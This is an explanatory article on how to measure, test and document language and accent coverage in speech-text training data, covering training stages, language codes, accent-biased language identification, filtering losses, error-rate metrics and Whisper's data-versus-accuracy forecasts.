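# Language and accent coverage in speech-text training data: how to measure it, test for gaps and document it

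## How models learn from speech and text, and what it means to cover a variety

Speech recognition software, which turns spoken language into written words, learns from large collections of recordings, most of them paired with text. Newer AI models that answer spoken questions directly learn from the same kind of collection. These collections hold far more of some languages than of others. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the recogniser that Alibaba's Qwen team describes in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) was trained mostly on Chinese and English at every stage. Coverage is also uneven within single languages, and a collection may hold plenty of speech in the standard form but almost none in a regional or foreign accent.

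Linguists use the term "variety" for any form of a language, including a whole language, a dialect or an accent. Coverage means which varieties a collection holds and which speakers the finished model can serve. Gaps in coverage cause problems outside the laboratory. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) give the examples of doctors who dictate patient notes and employers who screen applicants by their speech.

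### Two ways to build a voice assistant

The older design chains two systems. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, and a language model (a program that reads and writes text) answers from the transcript, without access to the sound. If two people ask the same question in different accents and the recogniser produces the same transcript, the language model gets identical input. An accent can therefore make the answer worse only by causing transcription errors.

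In a speech-text model, a network called an audio encoder turns sound into lists of numbers and passes them directly to the language model, without first transcribing the speech. These numbers carry information beyond the words. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) names accent and perceived gender among the cues that earlier systems removed by transcribing speech first.

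Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, tested how much accent information remains in the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The speech-text model Qwen2-Audio also uses this encoder. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal numbers to tell apart four accents of English (New Zealand, Welsh Valleys, South African and Indian). The classifier got 97.0% of 337 test clips right, where guessing would give about 25%, even though Whisper had not been trained with accent labels.

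The rest of the model may not use the accent. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traces speaking style, a related property, through several models. Style is easy to detect late in the audio encoder, but the signal drops sharply where the language model begins in one model and passes through almost intact in another. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked three speech-text models to name the speaker's accent from six options. Across 180 recordings, the models answered "Mainstream US English" 171 times and were right 19.4% of the time, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing.

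There is some evidence that the new design often behaves like the old one. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared each speech-text model, question by question, with a chain of Whisper and the same language model that the speech-text model contains. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, the speech-text model Ultravox and its matching chain gave the same wrong answer in 96% of the cases where both were wrong. Qwen2-Audio diverged from its chain considerably more. The results suggest that correct answers still depend mostly on recognizing the words accurately, which is why most coverage tests measure transcription. But Billa tested older models and did not vary accent, so the results don't show that accent has no effect on answers.

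### The training stages, and where a variety can drop out

Qwen3.8-Omni, a speech-text model from September 2026 that also takes images and video, is a good example because the Qwen team describes its training in order in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026).

The encoder receives sound as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each band of pitch holds from moment to moment. It compresses the spectrogram into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent about 160 milliseconds of sound. To teach the encoder which differences in sound matter, the developers train it on recordings transcribed by an existing speech recogniser, Qwen3-ASR. The recordings cover more than 20 languages, with Chinese, English and all other languages in the ratio 3.5 : 3.5 : 3. The previous model's encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio in the same ratio, according to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). If the ratio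 counts hours, the previous encoder's training data had 14 million hours each of Chinese and English and 12 million hours of all other languages combined.

A variety can be missing from training data because nobody collected it or because a filter removed it. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (Udandarao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline, built largely at Apple, that starts from more than 10 million hours of web audio. Whisper predicts the language of each recording, a step called language identification, and the pipeline discards everything not labelled English. This would also remove English recordings that Whisper mislabels because of the speaker's accent. The pipeline then discards recordings whose machine-made transcripts are empty or full of repetitions, which a recogniser tends to produce when it fails to recognise the speech.

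A recording can also stay in the training data with a wrong transcript. Qwen3-ASR supports 30 languages and 22 Chinese dialects. It will usually still produce text for speech in other languages or dialects, and the encoder then learns from that text. A variety could therefore have plenty of audio but garbled transcripts, which a count of hours would not reveal.

Some developers first train an encoder on speech without transcripts, so a variety can be in the model's audio data but missing from its text. The encoder in *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) learns by filling in masked stretches of speech. It trains on tens of millions of hours of audio, mostly in Mandarin and English, and a second phase increases the share of Chinese dialects. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar start, followed by training on machine-made transcripts, mainly in Chinese and English.

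**Alignment.** The language model can't yet use the finished encoder's output because it was trained on other data. The developers therefore freeze the language model and train on pairs of audio and text. They first adjust small connecting layers, called adapters, and then the encoder, until the encoder's output is close to the language model's representations of the corresponding words. If a variety has no pairs at this stage, how well the model handles it depends on how closely it resembles varieties that do.

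**Joint training.** Next the developers unfreeze the whole model and train it on about 2.5 trillion tokens. Audio accounts for 0.7 trillion of these, a little over a quarter, while text accounts for 1.1 trillion and video with sound for another 0.3 trillion. In the previous model, audio was nearly half of about 4 trillion tokens. At 160 milliseconds per token, 0.7 trillion tokens would be roughly 31 million hours of sound. The true total would be lower if the token count includes transcripts, and any recording used twice would be counted twice. The published figures divide the data by type, so an outsider cannot tell from them how much of the audio is Bengali or Scottish. Two further stages, which matter less here, adapt the model to handle long inputs more efficiently.

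**Post-training.** Finally, the developers teach the model how to answer. For the previous model, they took questions that existed as both text and speech, and trained it to give the spoken version the same answer it had given the written one. This should weaken any influence of accent on the answers, at least for the accents in those recordings. A variety can be well represented in the earlier stages and still be missing from this one.

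### Language, dialect, accent

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including the pronunciation of people who learned it later in life, such as French-accented Spanish. A dialect also differs from the standard language in words and grammar. The two overlap, and Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues give Texan English as an example of both. The distinction is still useful for training data because a missing accent is a gap in the recordings, whereas a missing dialect may also be a gap in the language model's training text, which may not contain the dialect's words.

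The border between dialect and language is even harder to draw. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) treat both as cultural constructs and describe them by criteria such as legal status, official spelling, use in schools and speakers' attitudes. They discuss Luxembourgish, which linguists long classed as a variety of German. Luxembourg gave it legal standing in 1984 and wrote it into the constitution as the national language in 2023, and neither change required people to speak differently. Linguists can use the term "variety" without settling such disputes. As *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) points out, Scots is a variety whether one regards it as a dialect of English or as a separate language.

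Chinese shows how the dispute affects a developer's list. Mandarin and Cantonese speakers cannot understand each other without study, but they share a written standard, and Chinese speakers commonly call both dialects of one language. Qwen3-ASR's table of supported languages and dialects lists Cantonese as a language. Its dialect column contains two kinds of Cantonese, each labelled an "accent", along with "Wu language", "Minnan language" and 18 place names. One of these places is Zhejiang, a province where most local speech is Wu. The entry could therefore mean a kind of Wu, even though Wu has its own entry, or Mandarin with a Zhejiang accent.

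Arabic has one entry, which covers everything from Moroccan to Iraqi speech as well as the written standard. The advertised total of "52 languages and dialects" counts labels, so a developer who divided Arabic by country, as this table divides Chinese by province, could report a much longer list without adding any recordings.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The model covers Cantonese" might mean that the training data includes Cantonese, that the developer lists Cantonese as supported, or that the model works well for people who speak Cantonese. Any one of these can be true without the others.

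Checking the claim about data requires a training inventory, a count of hours and speakers for each variety. An inventory that lists only languages can mislead because, as Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues note, a collection can contain a lot of English but only its majority accent. Labels can also be wrong. Lutgen and colleagues report that sentences tagged as Luxembourgish in two large collections of web text are often German, Dutch or French. The data may also contain an unlisted variety, one that appears in neither the inventory nor the supported list because someone labelled its speech as another variety.

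The supported list is the developer's claim, and it can include many more languages than the training data is known to cover. Qwen3.8-Omni's list has 74 languages, while the description of its encoder's training data mentions only "more than 20". Data for the others may have been added in later training stages, or the model may handle them because they resemble related languages with more data. The list doesn't distinguish these cases.

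The number of languages a model supports doesn't measure quality either. The Qwen team claims the same 113 languages and dialects of speech input for Qwen3.8-Omni as for its predecessor, but on a test of 60 languages, a smaller edition of the newer model has an average error rate of 9.3%, against 7.2% for the older model. An average over 60 languages can also hide a few on which the model is close to useless.

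### Scoring a transcript

The usual measure of "works well" is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, one lines up the model's transcript with what the person actually said, using as few corrections as possible, and counts the wrong words (*S*, for substitutions), the missing words (*D*, for deletions) and the added words (*I*, for insertions). Then one divides by *N*, the number of words spoken:

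$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "the ferry leaves the old harbour at noon" and the model writes "the fairy leaves the harbour at at noon".

| Spoken | the | ferry | leaves | the | old | harbour | at | – | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | the | fairy | leaves | the | – | harbour | at | at | noon |
| Error | | wrong | | | missing | | | added | |

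That is three errors in eight spoken words, a WER of 37.5%. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The spoken sentence has 33 letters, not counting spaces. The transcript has two wrong letters in "fairy", omits the three letters of "old" and adds the two letters of "at", so the CER is 7/33, or about 21%. The CER is usually lower than the WER for the same transcript, and the two are not comparable.

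CER is a better measure than WER for Chinese, which puts no spaces between words, and for varieties without settled spelling. Luxembourgish has an official spelling, but schools hardly teach it, so two competent writers may spell the same word differently. WER counts that difference as a whole wrong word, while CER counts only the letters that differ, often one or two.

Both measures count every error equally, regardless of its effect on meaning. In one of Billa's examples, "mountie" was transcribed as "Amante". Only one word was wrong, but it was the clue that pointed to Canada, and both the speech-text model and its matching chain answered New York instead of the correct answer, Toronto.

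A WER exceeds 100% when the errors outnumber the words spoken, which is possible because the number of added words has no limit. If someone asks "what time is it" and the model, told to transcribe, writes "sorry I do not have a clock here", the four wrong words and four added ones give a WER of 200% against the four words spoken. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found a WER of 116.2% for the small speech-text model LFM2-Audio on Indian-accented English, and traced its high error rates to the model sometimes answering the question instead of transcribing it. Two other speech-text models scored 8.0% and 8.4% on the same accent, so the speech was clear enough to transcribe. A score above 100% is a good reason to read the transcripts before concluding anything about the accent. LFM2-Audio did far better on southern British English, at 15.1%, but with only two cloned voices for each accent, the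 test can't show whether the Indian accent or something else about those voices caused the model to answer.

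## Taking an inventory of the languages and accents in a speech collection

A bad test score may come from missing training data, but confirming this requires counting the data, which only the people who hold it can do properly. They need a table with a row for each variety and columns for hours, speakers and type of speech, such as reading aloud or conversation. To build it, they record where each source came from, assign language codes, check the codes against the audio, estimate the accents, and then count. They should count both the raw collection and what remains after cleaning, because cleaning can remove far more of one variety than of another.

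### Recording the sources

The record for each source should include who decided which language it was in, and how. *YODAS* (2024), a collection of YouTube speech, inferred the language from each video's list of subtitles, but warns that both users and YouTube's language detection can misidentify the language.

A single speech collection can combine very different sources. The transcribed training speech for Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser that Meta released in November 2025, totals 120,710 hours in 1,690 languages (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, *Omnilingual ASR*, 2025). About 15,000 hours came from public datasets, and most of the rest came from Meta's internal and licensed data and from partners. One partner project, African Next Voices, supplied 7,200 hours in 13 languages, an average of roughly 550 hours per language. A fund run by Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects recordings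 from volunteers, supplied 1,940 hours in 177 languages, an average of about 11 hours per language.

Meta also paid for new recordings, the Omnilingual ASR Corpus, which total 3,350 hours in 348 languages. The plan was to record ten native speakers of each language for an hour each. Speakers answered questions in their own words, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. Some speakers were less comfortable writing their language, or had no device that supported its script. In those cases, typists prepared the transcripts or someone digitised handwritten notes later, and each extra step made errors more likely.

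The recogniser's encoder first learned from a much larger collection of untranscribed speech, with 3.84 million hours in 1,239 languages and another 460,000 hours on which nobody had run language identification. An inventory needs a row for "unknown", which here would hold over a tenth of the audio.

Synthetic speech also needs its own row. Apple's training data, described by Udandarao and colleagues, contains 8.03 million hours of web audio and about 5.6 million hours of web documents read aloud by text-to-speech software. The developers used voices from five accents for the larger of the two synthetic sets. The synthetic hours probably add very few voices, although they add a great deal of vocabulary.

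### Choosing language codes

Most inventories start from ISO 639-3, an international standard that gives each language a three-letter code. Some of its codes are too broad to be useful. Its 63 "macrolanguage" codes group related varieties, and the one for Malay, *msa*, covers 36 other codes, including those for Indonesian and Minangkabau. Anyone who files recordings under *msa* cannot later tell how many are in Minangkabau. Keren and colleagues avoided macrolanguage codes where they could.

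Other codes omit differences that matter to speakers. Romansh, a language of Switzerland, has one ISO code but several written forms. Keren and colleagues separated two of them, Vallader and Sutsilvan, with codes from Glottolog, a finer catalogue of languages and dialects. For Ladin, where speakers dispute Glottolog's classification, they used names that the community supports. They also added a code for the script, so Mandarin has separate entries for traditional and simplified characters. The full label for Sutsilvan, *roh_Latn_suts1235*, combines the codes for Romansh, Latin script and the Sutsilvan variety.

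Meta's team also required each candidate language to have an established writing system that its speakers understand and use often. This excludes spoken varieties that nobody writes regularly, however many people speak them. The rule is reasonable for a recogniser, which must output text, but it means that "more than 1,600 languages" counts only languages with such a writing system. The team also gave low priority to constructed and extinct languages, and to languages that earlier recognisers already covered.

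Even a valid language code can be assigned to the wrong recordings. Many languages also have several names, and a supplier who doesn't find the name they use in the standard may invent a private code for a language that already has an official one. To check for such errors, Meta's team had speakers recruited by one supplier examine samples collected by another. They found wrong codes in 20 of the 206 languages they checked, with Arabic and Fula (a group of West African varieties) especially difficult. Each check covered at most five recordings and ten transcripts, so the result can't give an error rate for the whole corpus. It does show that a few hours of listening per language can find errors that measuring the amount of audio would miss.

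### What a count of hours hides

Xiaomi's OmniVoice turns text into speech, so it has the opposite job to a recogniser, but it learns from the same kind of paired data. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVoice*, list training hours for all 646 languages the model supports, as OpenAI did for Whisper's languages. The total is about 581,000 hours from 50 public datasets. These are some of the entries:

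| Language | Hours |
|---|---|
| English | 206,061 |
| Chinese | 111,343 |
| Japanese | 36,914 |
| French | 23,675 |
| Belarusian | 1,809 |
| Esperanto | 1,397 |
| Bengali | 272 |
| Hindi | 117 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 23 |
| Bhojpuri | 10 |
| Haitian | 0.04 |

English and Chinese account for 55% of the hours. Among the other languages, the number of hours has little to do with the number of speakers. Esperanto, a constructed language, has twelve times as many hours as Hindi, perhaps because one source, Common Voice, depends on who volunteers. Hundreds of languages have close to 10 hours, which was the target for each language in another source, the Omnilingual ASR Corpus. The 646 supported languages include Haitian, which has less than two and a half minutes of speech.

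The table also divides some languages much more finely than others. Arabic has more than ten entries, including Egyptian, Gulf, Libyan and Hijazi. English has only one, so its 206,061 hours could contain almost any mix of accents.

The hours a model trains on can differ from the hours in the collection, because developers often repeat the small languages. Zhu and colleagues set the number of repetitions for language *i* as

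$$r_i = \max\left(1, \text{round}\left(\left(\frac{D_{\max}}{D_i}\right)^{0.2}\right)\right)$$

where *D* stands for hours and the maximum is English. A language with 10 hours gets seven repetitions, so the model trains on 70 hours of it but hears no new voices. An inventory should give the unrepeated figure.

The inventory should also count speakers. Meta's team could not always find ten speakers of a language, and some speakers recorded more than an hour each, so some languages reached ten hours with fewer than ten speakers. The effective number of speakers, $1/\sum p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is each person's share of the hours, is a simple measure of how far a few people dominate. If one person recorded seven hours and three others recorded an hour each, the sum is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the effective number is 1.9 rather than 4.

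Web audio makes it harder to count people. Apple's pipeline first runs diarization software, which marks who is speaking when but numbers the speakers separately in each recording. A podcast host who appears in 100 episodes would count as 100 people unless someone matches voices or accounts across files.

An inventory should also record the type of speech, because most of the available audio for many small languages is someone reading scripture. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) has 3,469 hours of scripture readings in 37 languages, about 94 hours each, compared with the 10 hours of conversation-like speech in Meta's corpus. Keren and colleagues point out that an earlier Bible collection covering nearly 700 languages lacks variety in topic, reading style and speakers. Hours of scripture and conversation belong in separate columns, because a combined total would suggest that a model had learned how people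 talk when it had mostly learned how a few of them read.

### Checking the language by machine

A million hours of speech is too much to check by ear, so developers use language identification software to find recordings with the wrong language label. But this software makes systematic errors on accented speech.

*Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested language identifiers from Meta's MMS project on three collections of English speech from people whose first language was not English. The version that covers 4,017 languages labelled 93% of the clips as English in one collection, 57% in another and 14% in Svarah, a collection of English from India. Most of the wrong labels were the speaker's first language, or a language related to it or in contact with it. For example, the identifier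 labelled Hindi-accented English as Punjabi or Telugu.

The three collections also differ in how people made the recordings, so the distance between 14% and 93% isn't a pure measure of accent. A second experiment makes accent the likely main cause. From native speech alone, the researchers found the direction in the identifier's internal numbers that best separates English from the other languages. If *x* is the list of numbers for a clip and *û* is that direction, they replaced *x* with

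$$x' = x - (\hat{u}^\top x)\,\hat{u}$$

which deletes the clip's position along that one direction. Across five versions of the identifier, the share of Svarah clips recognised as English rose by 51 to 71 percentage points, while results for native speech hardly changed. Deleting random directions did nothing.

Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found the same problem with a different language identifier and in more languages. The identifier's accuracy fell from 93.4% on mainstream accents to 61.3% on foreign ones in German, and from 97.5% to 80.1% in French. In two English collections, it scored 87.6% and 73% on mainstream accents and about 56% to 57% on foreign ones.

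To find out why, they cut recordings into pieces as short as a quarter of a second and reversed the order of the pieces, which scrambles the sentences. The accuracy of two of the three identifiers hardly changed, so these evidently rely on short stretches of sound, where an accent is strongest, and very little on words. The third was sensitive to order and was the most accurate on foreign accents. On accented conversation, its accuracy was 84% when it labelled two-second pieces separately and took a majority vote, compared with 76% for eight-second pieces. The same method made one of the others less accurate, so anyone who wants to use it should test it on their own data first.

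There is less measured evidence on regional dialects than on foreign accents. The nearest case involves a small language, Maltese. *MOSEL* (2024), a collection of speech in European Union languages, takes about 9,000 hours of Maltese from VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament. Whisper labelled 77.1% of it as Maltese, 9.9% as English, 3.5% as Italian and 1.9% as Arabic. The team removed everything not labelled Maltese, "to be on the safe side". Some of the removed speech was no doubt English, but some may well have been Maltese, which is related to Arabic and has many Italian words. The percentages don't show how much was mislabelled.

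Even a successful filter discards some correctly labelled speech. In *VoxLingua107* (2020), a YouTube collection in 107 languages, filtering cut the share of wrongly labelled segments from 15% to 2% but kept only 90% of the correctly labelled ones. For every 1,000 segments, that would mean losing 85 good ones to remove about 134 bad ones. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) set a separate threshold for each language, which is fairer than one threshold for all, but still lost 7.9% of its test clips. The accent results suggest that the good segments a filter removes are not a random selection. If they were, losing them would hardly matter. It's safer to treat the software's label as a second opinion, store it beside the original one, and have someone listen to a sample of the segments where the two disagree.

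### Estimating accents

Language codes don't record accent, and accent labels are usually missing. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which compares speech recognisers on standard and minority varieties of English, quotes a description of Common Voice's 2021 English release as having over 75,000 speakers, only some of whom gave their accent.

Existing labels are often hard to compare. Bafna and Wiesner had to sort free-text descriptions in one collection into 35 groups by hand, and found a single "African" accent label in another. *SteerDuplex* (2026), which describes recordings from 2,998 speakers, has separate labels for the northeastern and midwestern United States but only one for all of Europe. *Voxlect* (2025), a test of dialect classifiers in 11 language groups, discards English clips labelled "British" because the label doesn't distinguish Scottish speech from other British speech.

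When speakers haven't described their own accents, some researchers infer them from other information. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (2022) took the nationality of public figures from Wikipedia. This takes little effort, but nationality is a weak guide to the accent of anyone who grew up abroad. Labelling speakers this way also raises a privacy question, because an accent can reveal where someone comes from. The *SteerDuplex* team recorded accents only when contributors volunteered them, and used them to check the coverage of the whole collection, not to profile individuals.

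A classifier can label everything, and the 97% accuracy on four accents in the Whisper experiment described earlier might make this look like a solved problem. That classifier only had to choose among four accents it had trained on, in roughly equal numbers. A real collection has many more, and most of them are rare. Suppose an accent makes up 4% of a collection, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of it but also flags 5% of everything else. The classifier would then report

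$$0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.084$$

or 8.4%, more than double the truth, and over half of the flagged clips would be wrong. If both error rates are known, one can work backwards to the true share. But they have to be the error rates for this collection, and finding those takes human listeners anyway.

It's often simpler to estimate the share of a single accent by using the listeners from the start. If people who know the accent hear 1,000 clips, each from a different randomly chosen recording, and identify it in 40, the estimate is 4%, with a margin of about 1.2 points either way. In a collection of 10,000 hours, that is between 280 and 520 hours, assuming recordings of similar length. This is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a small presence from none. Much rarer accents need a bigger sample, or one drawn from places where they are likely to occur.

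### What cleaning removes

Apple's pipeline is typical. It starts with podcasts, interviews and talks from which the developers had already removed music, adverts and background noise. After diarization and the English-only filter described earlier, Whisper, an internal Siri model and Nvidia's Parakeet each transcribe every segment, and a voting method called ROVER merges their transcripts word by word. In one published example, Siri's model produced "it as a compliment" and Parakeet produced "it's compliment", but the merged transcript had Whisper's correct version, "it was a compliment". The filter for repetitive transcripts then discards any in which a run of 15 tokens occurs more than five times, and a last step drops fragments shorter than 0.2 seconds. Voting corrects errors that only one recogniser makes, so it does little for an accent that all three transcribe poorly.

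The 8.03 million hours that remain are at most about 80% of the original 10 million or more, but the two totals don't show what each step removed or whose speech it was. *OLMoASR* (2025), which describes an open recogniser and its data, gives the percentage removed at each step. A useful inventory needs at least these percentages, and ideally breaks them down by variety.

**Filters that depend on an older recogniser.** Many developers discard recordings when a recogniser has little confidence in its own transcript, or when its transcript disagrees with another one. Speech that the recogniser handles badly is therefore the most likely to be discarded. *Granary* (2025), a collection in 25 European languages, used Whisper to write its transcripts and kept 60.7% of about 1.06 million hours. *Granary* notes that Whisper is less accurate in languages with little data. Those languages probably lost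 a larger share of their recordings, but the overall rate doesn't show losses by language.

*Large-scale ASR Domain Adaptation using Self- and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) comes closer to measuring the effect. Its confidence filter removed 24% of the recordings of the kind of speech the researchers wanted the model to learn, and the recogniser that wrote the transcripts tended to be more confident on speech similar to its own training data. However, the speech differed in the kind of recording, not in accent. There seems to be no direct published count of how much speech in each accent such a filter removes.

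At least one team acted on the suspicion. *Scaling ASR Improves Zero and Few Shot Learning* (2021) describes how filters, including ones for low confidence and disagreement, cut 4 million hours of Facebook videos to 1.3 million. To preserve diversity, the researchers kept every video uploaded from outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The rule takes very little work to apply, but it is crude, since it doesn't protect videos uploaded by an Indian speaker in London.

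Filtering doesn't always improve the model. *StreamHear* (2026) tested it on machine-made transcripts of company earnings calls, including a set from companies around the world chosen for its accented English. On that set, training on the quarter of the transcripts with the highest confidence gave a WER of 11.99%, and training on all of them gave 11.76%. The recogniser that produced the transcripts had already been adapted to this kind of call, which probably helped. In *YODAS v3* (2026), the best models for six of seven languages, all except English, trained without any filter on how well the audio matched the text. The previous version of the collection had needed heavy filtering, and training could fail altogether without it, so whether filtering helps depends on how bad the worst data is.

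*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) suggests asking whether a recording is hard but valid, and should stay, or has the wrong transcript. Keren and colleagues took a similar approach with the Omnilingual ASR Corpus. They ran a recogniser over it, compared the output with the human transcripts, and examined examples from each source before choosing that source's threshold, to remove only pairs that were clearly wrong. A later step could still remove transcripts with rare characters. They dropped characters with fewer than five occurrences in the corpus from the model's alphabet, then dropped any transcript in which at least 15% of the tokens were unknown.

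Sound-quality filters usually rely on software that predicts the score a listener would give a recording. *Identity-Faithful Audio-Visual Target Speaker Extraction with REAL-2MIX and VOXBLINK2-AVSE* (2026) keeps only speech that a scorer called DNSMOS rates at 3.3 or more out of 5. It reports that recordings with heavy noise, echo, background music or compression damage score lowest. Cheap phones and weak connections produce some of the same faults, so these filters plausibly remove a larger share of speech from people who depend on them. The evidence so far doesn't include a measurement by type of phone or by accent.

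*DNSMOS* (2020) introduced this scorer and compared its rankings of clips with listeners' rankings. For the first version, the correlation was 0.78 for English (1 would be the same order) and 0.51 for tonal languages, in which pitch changes the meaning of words. Later versions in the same paper reached at least 0.81. A low correlation means that the filter's choices are closer to random for those languages, not that it consistently scores them too low. *MOS-Bias* (2026) found that scorers' predictions are closer to the ratings of male listeners than of female ones, but it did not test accents. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) did, and found that listeners judging real recordings did not rate their own accent as more natural than others. Naturalness is related to sound quality but isn't the same thing, so this is only mild evidence against the worry that scorers learn a bias against some accents from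 human ratings.

Developers can also repair a poor recording instead of discarding it. Zhu and colleagues ran speech restoration software on degraded audio for OmniVoice.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company holds 10,000 hours of speech labelled "English". A listening test suggests that 400 of those hours, from 800 speakers, are in one minority accent. The company applies three filters and repeats the count after each.

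| Stage | All hours | Minority-accent hours | Minority-accent speakers | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | 10,000 | 400 | 800 | 4.0% |
| After language identification | 9,360 | 240 | 560 | 2.6% |
| After the transcript filter | 8,376 | 168 | 420 | 2.0% |
| After the sound-quality filter | 7,513 | 126 | 300 | 1.7% |

Language identification keeps 60% of the minority accent and 95% of everything else. The 60% is close to what Bafna and Wiesner measured for foreign accents of English. The transcript filter keeps 70% of the minority accent and 90% of everything else, and the sound-quality filter keeps 75% and 90%. The rates for these two filters are guesses, since there are no published rates.

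The company keeps three quarters of its data overall, which would look unremarkable in a technical report, but the minority accent loses more than two thirds of its hours and five eighths of its speakers. Even the remaining count of 300 speakers may overstate how well the accent is covered. If ten podcast hosts recorded 60 of the remaining 126 hours, the other 290 people average about 14 minutes each.

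The discarded recordings are the best place to look for the loss. Language identification rejected 640 hours, and 160 of those, a quarter, are in an accent that makes up only 4% of the collection. Listeners who check 200 random rejected clips should find about 50 in that accent, compared with about 8 in 200 clips from the raw collection. If the company restored all 160 hours and left the other two filters unchanged, it would have 210 hours of the accent instead of 126.

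## Predicting accuracy from the amount of training data

An inventory of training hours by language lets someone roughly forecast which languages a model will handle badly before recording any tests. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Whisper, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Of these hours, 117,000 are transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English, 125,000 pair non-English speech with English translations, and the remaining 438,000 or so are English.

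They tested the finished model on FLEURS, a collection of Wikipedia sentences translated and read aloud in 102 languages, and compared the logarithm of each language's WER with the logarithm of its hours of transcribed training speech. The results fell near a straight line with a squared correlation of 0.83, so hours accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the WER. The slope implies that the WER halves for every 16-fold increase in training data.

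### From the line to a forecast

Because 16 is 2 to the fourth power, the rule says that errors shrink with the fourth root of the hours. For two languages with $h_1$ and $h_2$ hours,

$$\text{WER}_2 = \text{WER}_1 \times \left(\frac{h_1}{h_2}\right)^{1/4}$$

Twice the hours means only 16% fewer errors, and ten times the hours means 44% fewer.

The slope doesn't fix the height of the line, so a forecast has to start from a language with a known result. Swedish had 2,119 hours and a WER of 8.5%. For Estonian, with 41 hours, the forecast is

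$$8.5 \times \left(\frac{2119}{41}\right)^{1/4} = 8.5 \times 2.68 = 22.8\%$$

The measured WER was 21.9%, so the formula works well here. For Hebrew, with 688 hours, the same calculation gives 11.3%, but the measured WER was 27.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other languages, always starting from Swedish.

| Language | Hours | Forecast WER | Measured WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
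| Spanish | 11,100 | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Korean | 7,993 | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Vietnamese | 691 | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| Hebrew | 688 | 11.3% | 27.1% |
| Welsh | 73 | 19.7% | 33.0% |
| Azerbaijani | 47 | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Hindi | 12 | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| Bengali | 1.3 | 54.0% | 104.1% |

Starting from a different language would raise or lower all the forecasts together, so it wouldn't explain why Hebrew's WER was 2.6 times as high as Vietnamese's with almost the same number of hours of training data. The formula is good enough for deciding which languages to test first, but not for replacing the tests.

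### Why some languages miss the line

Radford and colleagues name Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean among the languages with much worse accuracy than predicted from their hours of training data. They suggest three possible causes but did not test which applies.

One factor is how much a language differs from the rest of the training data. Most of Whisper's training speech is in Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Spanish and Russian. Training on Spanish teaches a model much of what it needs for Portuguese, but very little that helps with Korean.

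The way Whisper produces text could also affect its accuracy. It builds text from tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list of about 52,000, ranging from a fragment of one character to a whole word. Software compiled the list by repeatedly joining bytes (the units in which computers store text) that often occur together. Common words in well-represented languages therefore tend to become single tokens, while words in a rare script stay split into several. A Hebrew letter takes two bytes and a Korean or Telugu character takes three, compared with one for a plain Latin letter. The more tokens a word needs, the more chances the model has to make a mistake. If it gets each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 94% of two-token words right but only 83% of six-token words.

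The table partly supports this explanation. Vietnamese, Azerbaijani and Estonian are not Indo-European either, but they use the Latin alphabet and their results were close to forecast. Hindi doesn't fit, since it has its own script but did better than forecast.

The third suggested cause is poor transcripts or labels. The clearest case is Whisper's translation data, which appeared to include 9,000 hours of Welsh, more than it had of French, Spanish or Russian, yet Whisper translated Welsh badly. Radford and colleagues inspected the data and found that most of the "Welsh" was English with English captions, which the language identifier had mislabelled. They suspect that such errors partly explain why the squared correlation between hours and quality was only 0.24 for translation. The transcription data was better protected against these errors because Whisper's developers kept a recording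 only if software assigned the same language to the audio and the transcript.

Scoring by words also accounts for some of Korean's distance from the line. Korean words are often long, and one wrong character makes the whole word wrong, whereas Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, so its "words" are short. A medium-sized Whisper had a higher word error rate on Korean (16.4%) than on Vietnamese (12.7%). *Comparison of Multilingual Self-Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Speech Pre-Training* (Rouditchenko, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) scored the same model by characters on the same sentences, and the character error rate was lower for Korean (5.8%) than for Vietnamese (7.0%).

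A language's WER can also differ from the predicted value on one test and not on another. Picheny (2026), in *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding*, ran Whisper on YouTube videos in seven languages. Spanish had 16 times as many training hours as Hebrew, so Hebrew's predicted WER was twice that of Spanish. Picheny saw no obvious difference between Hebrew and the other six languages, most of which had a WER between 25% and 30%.

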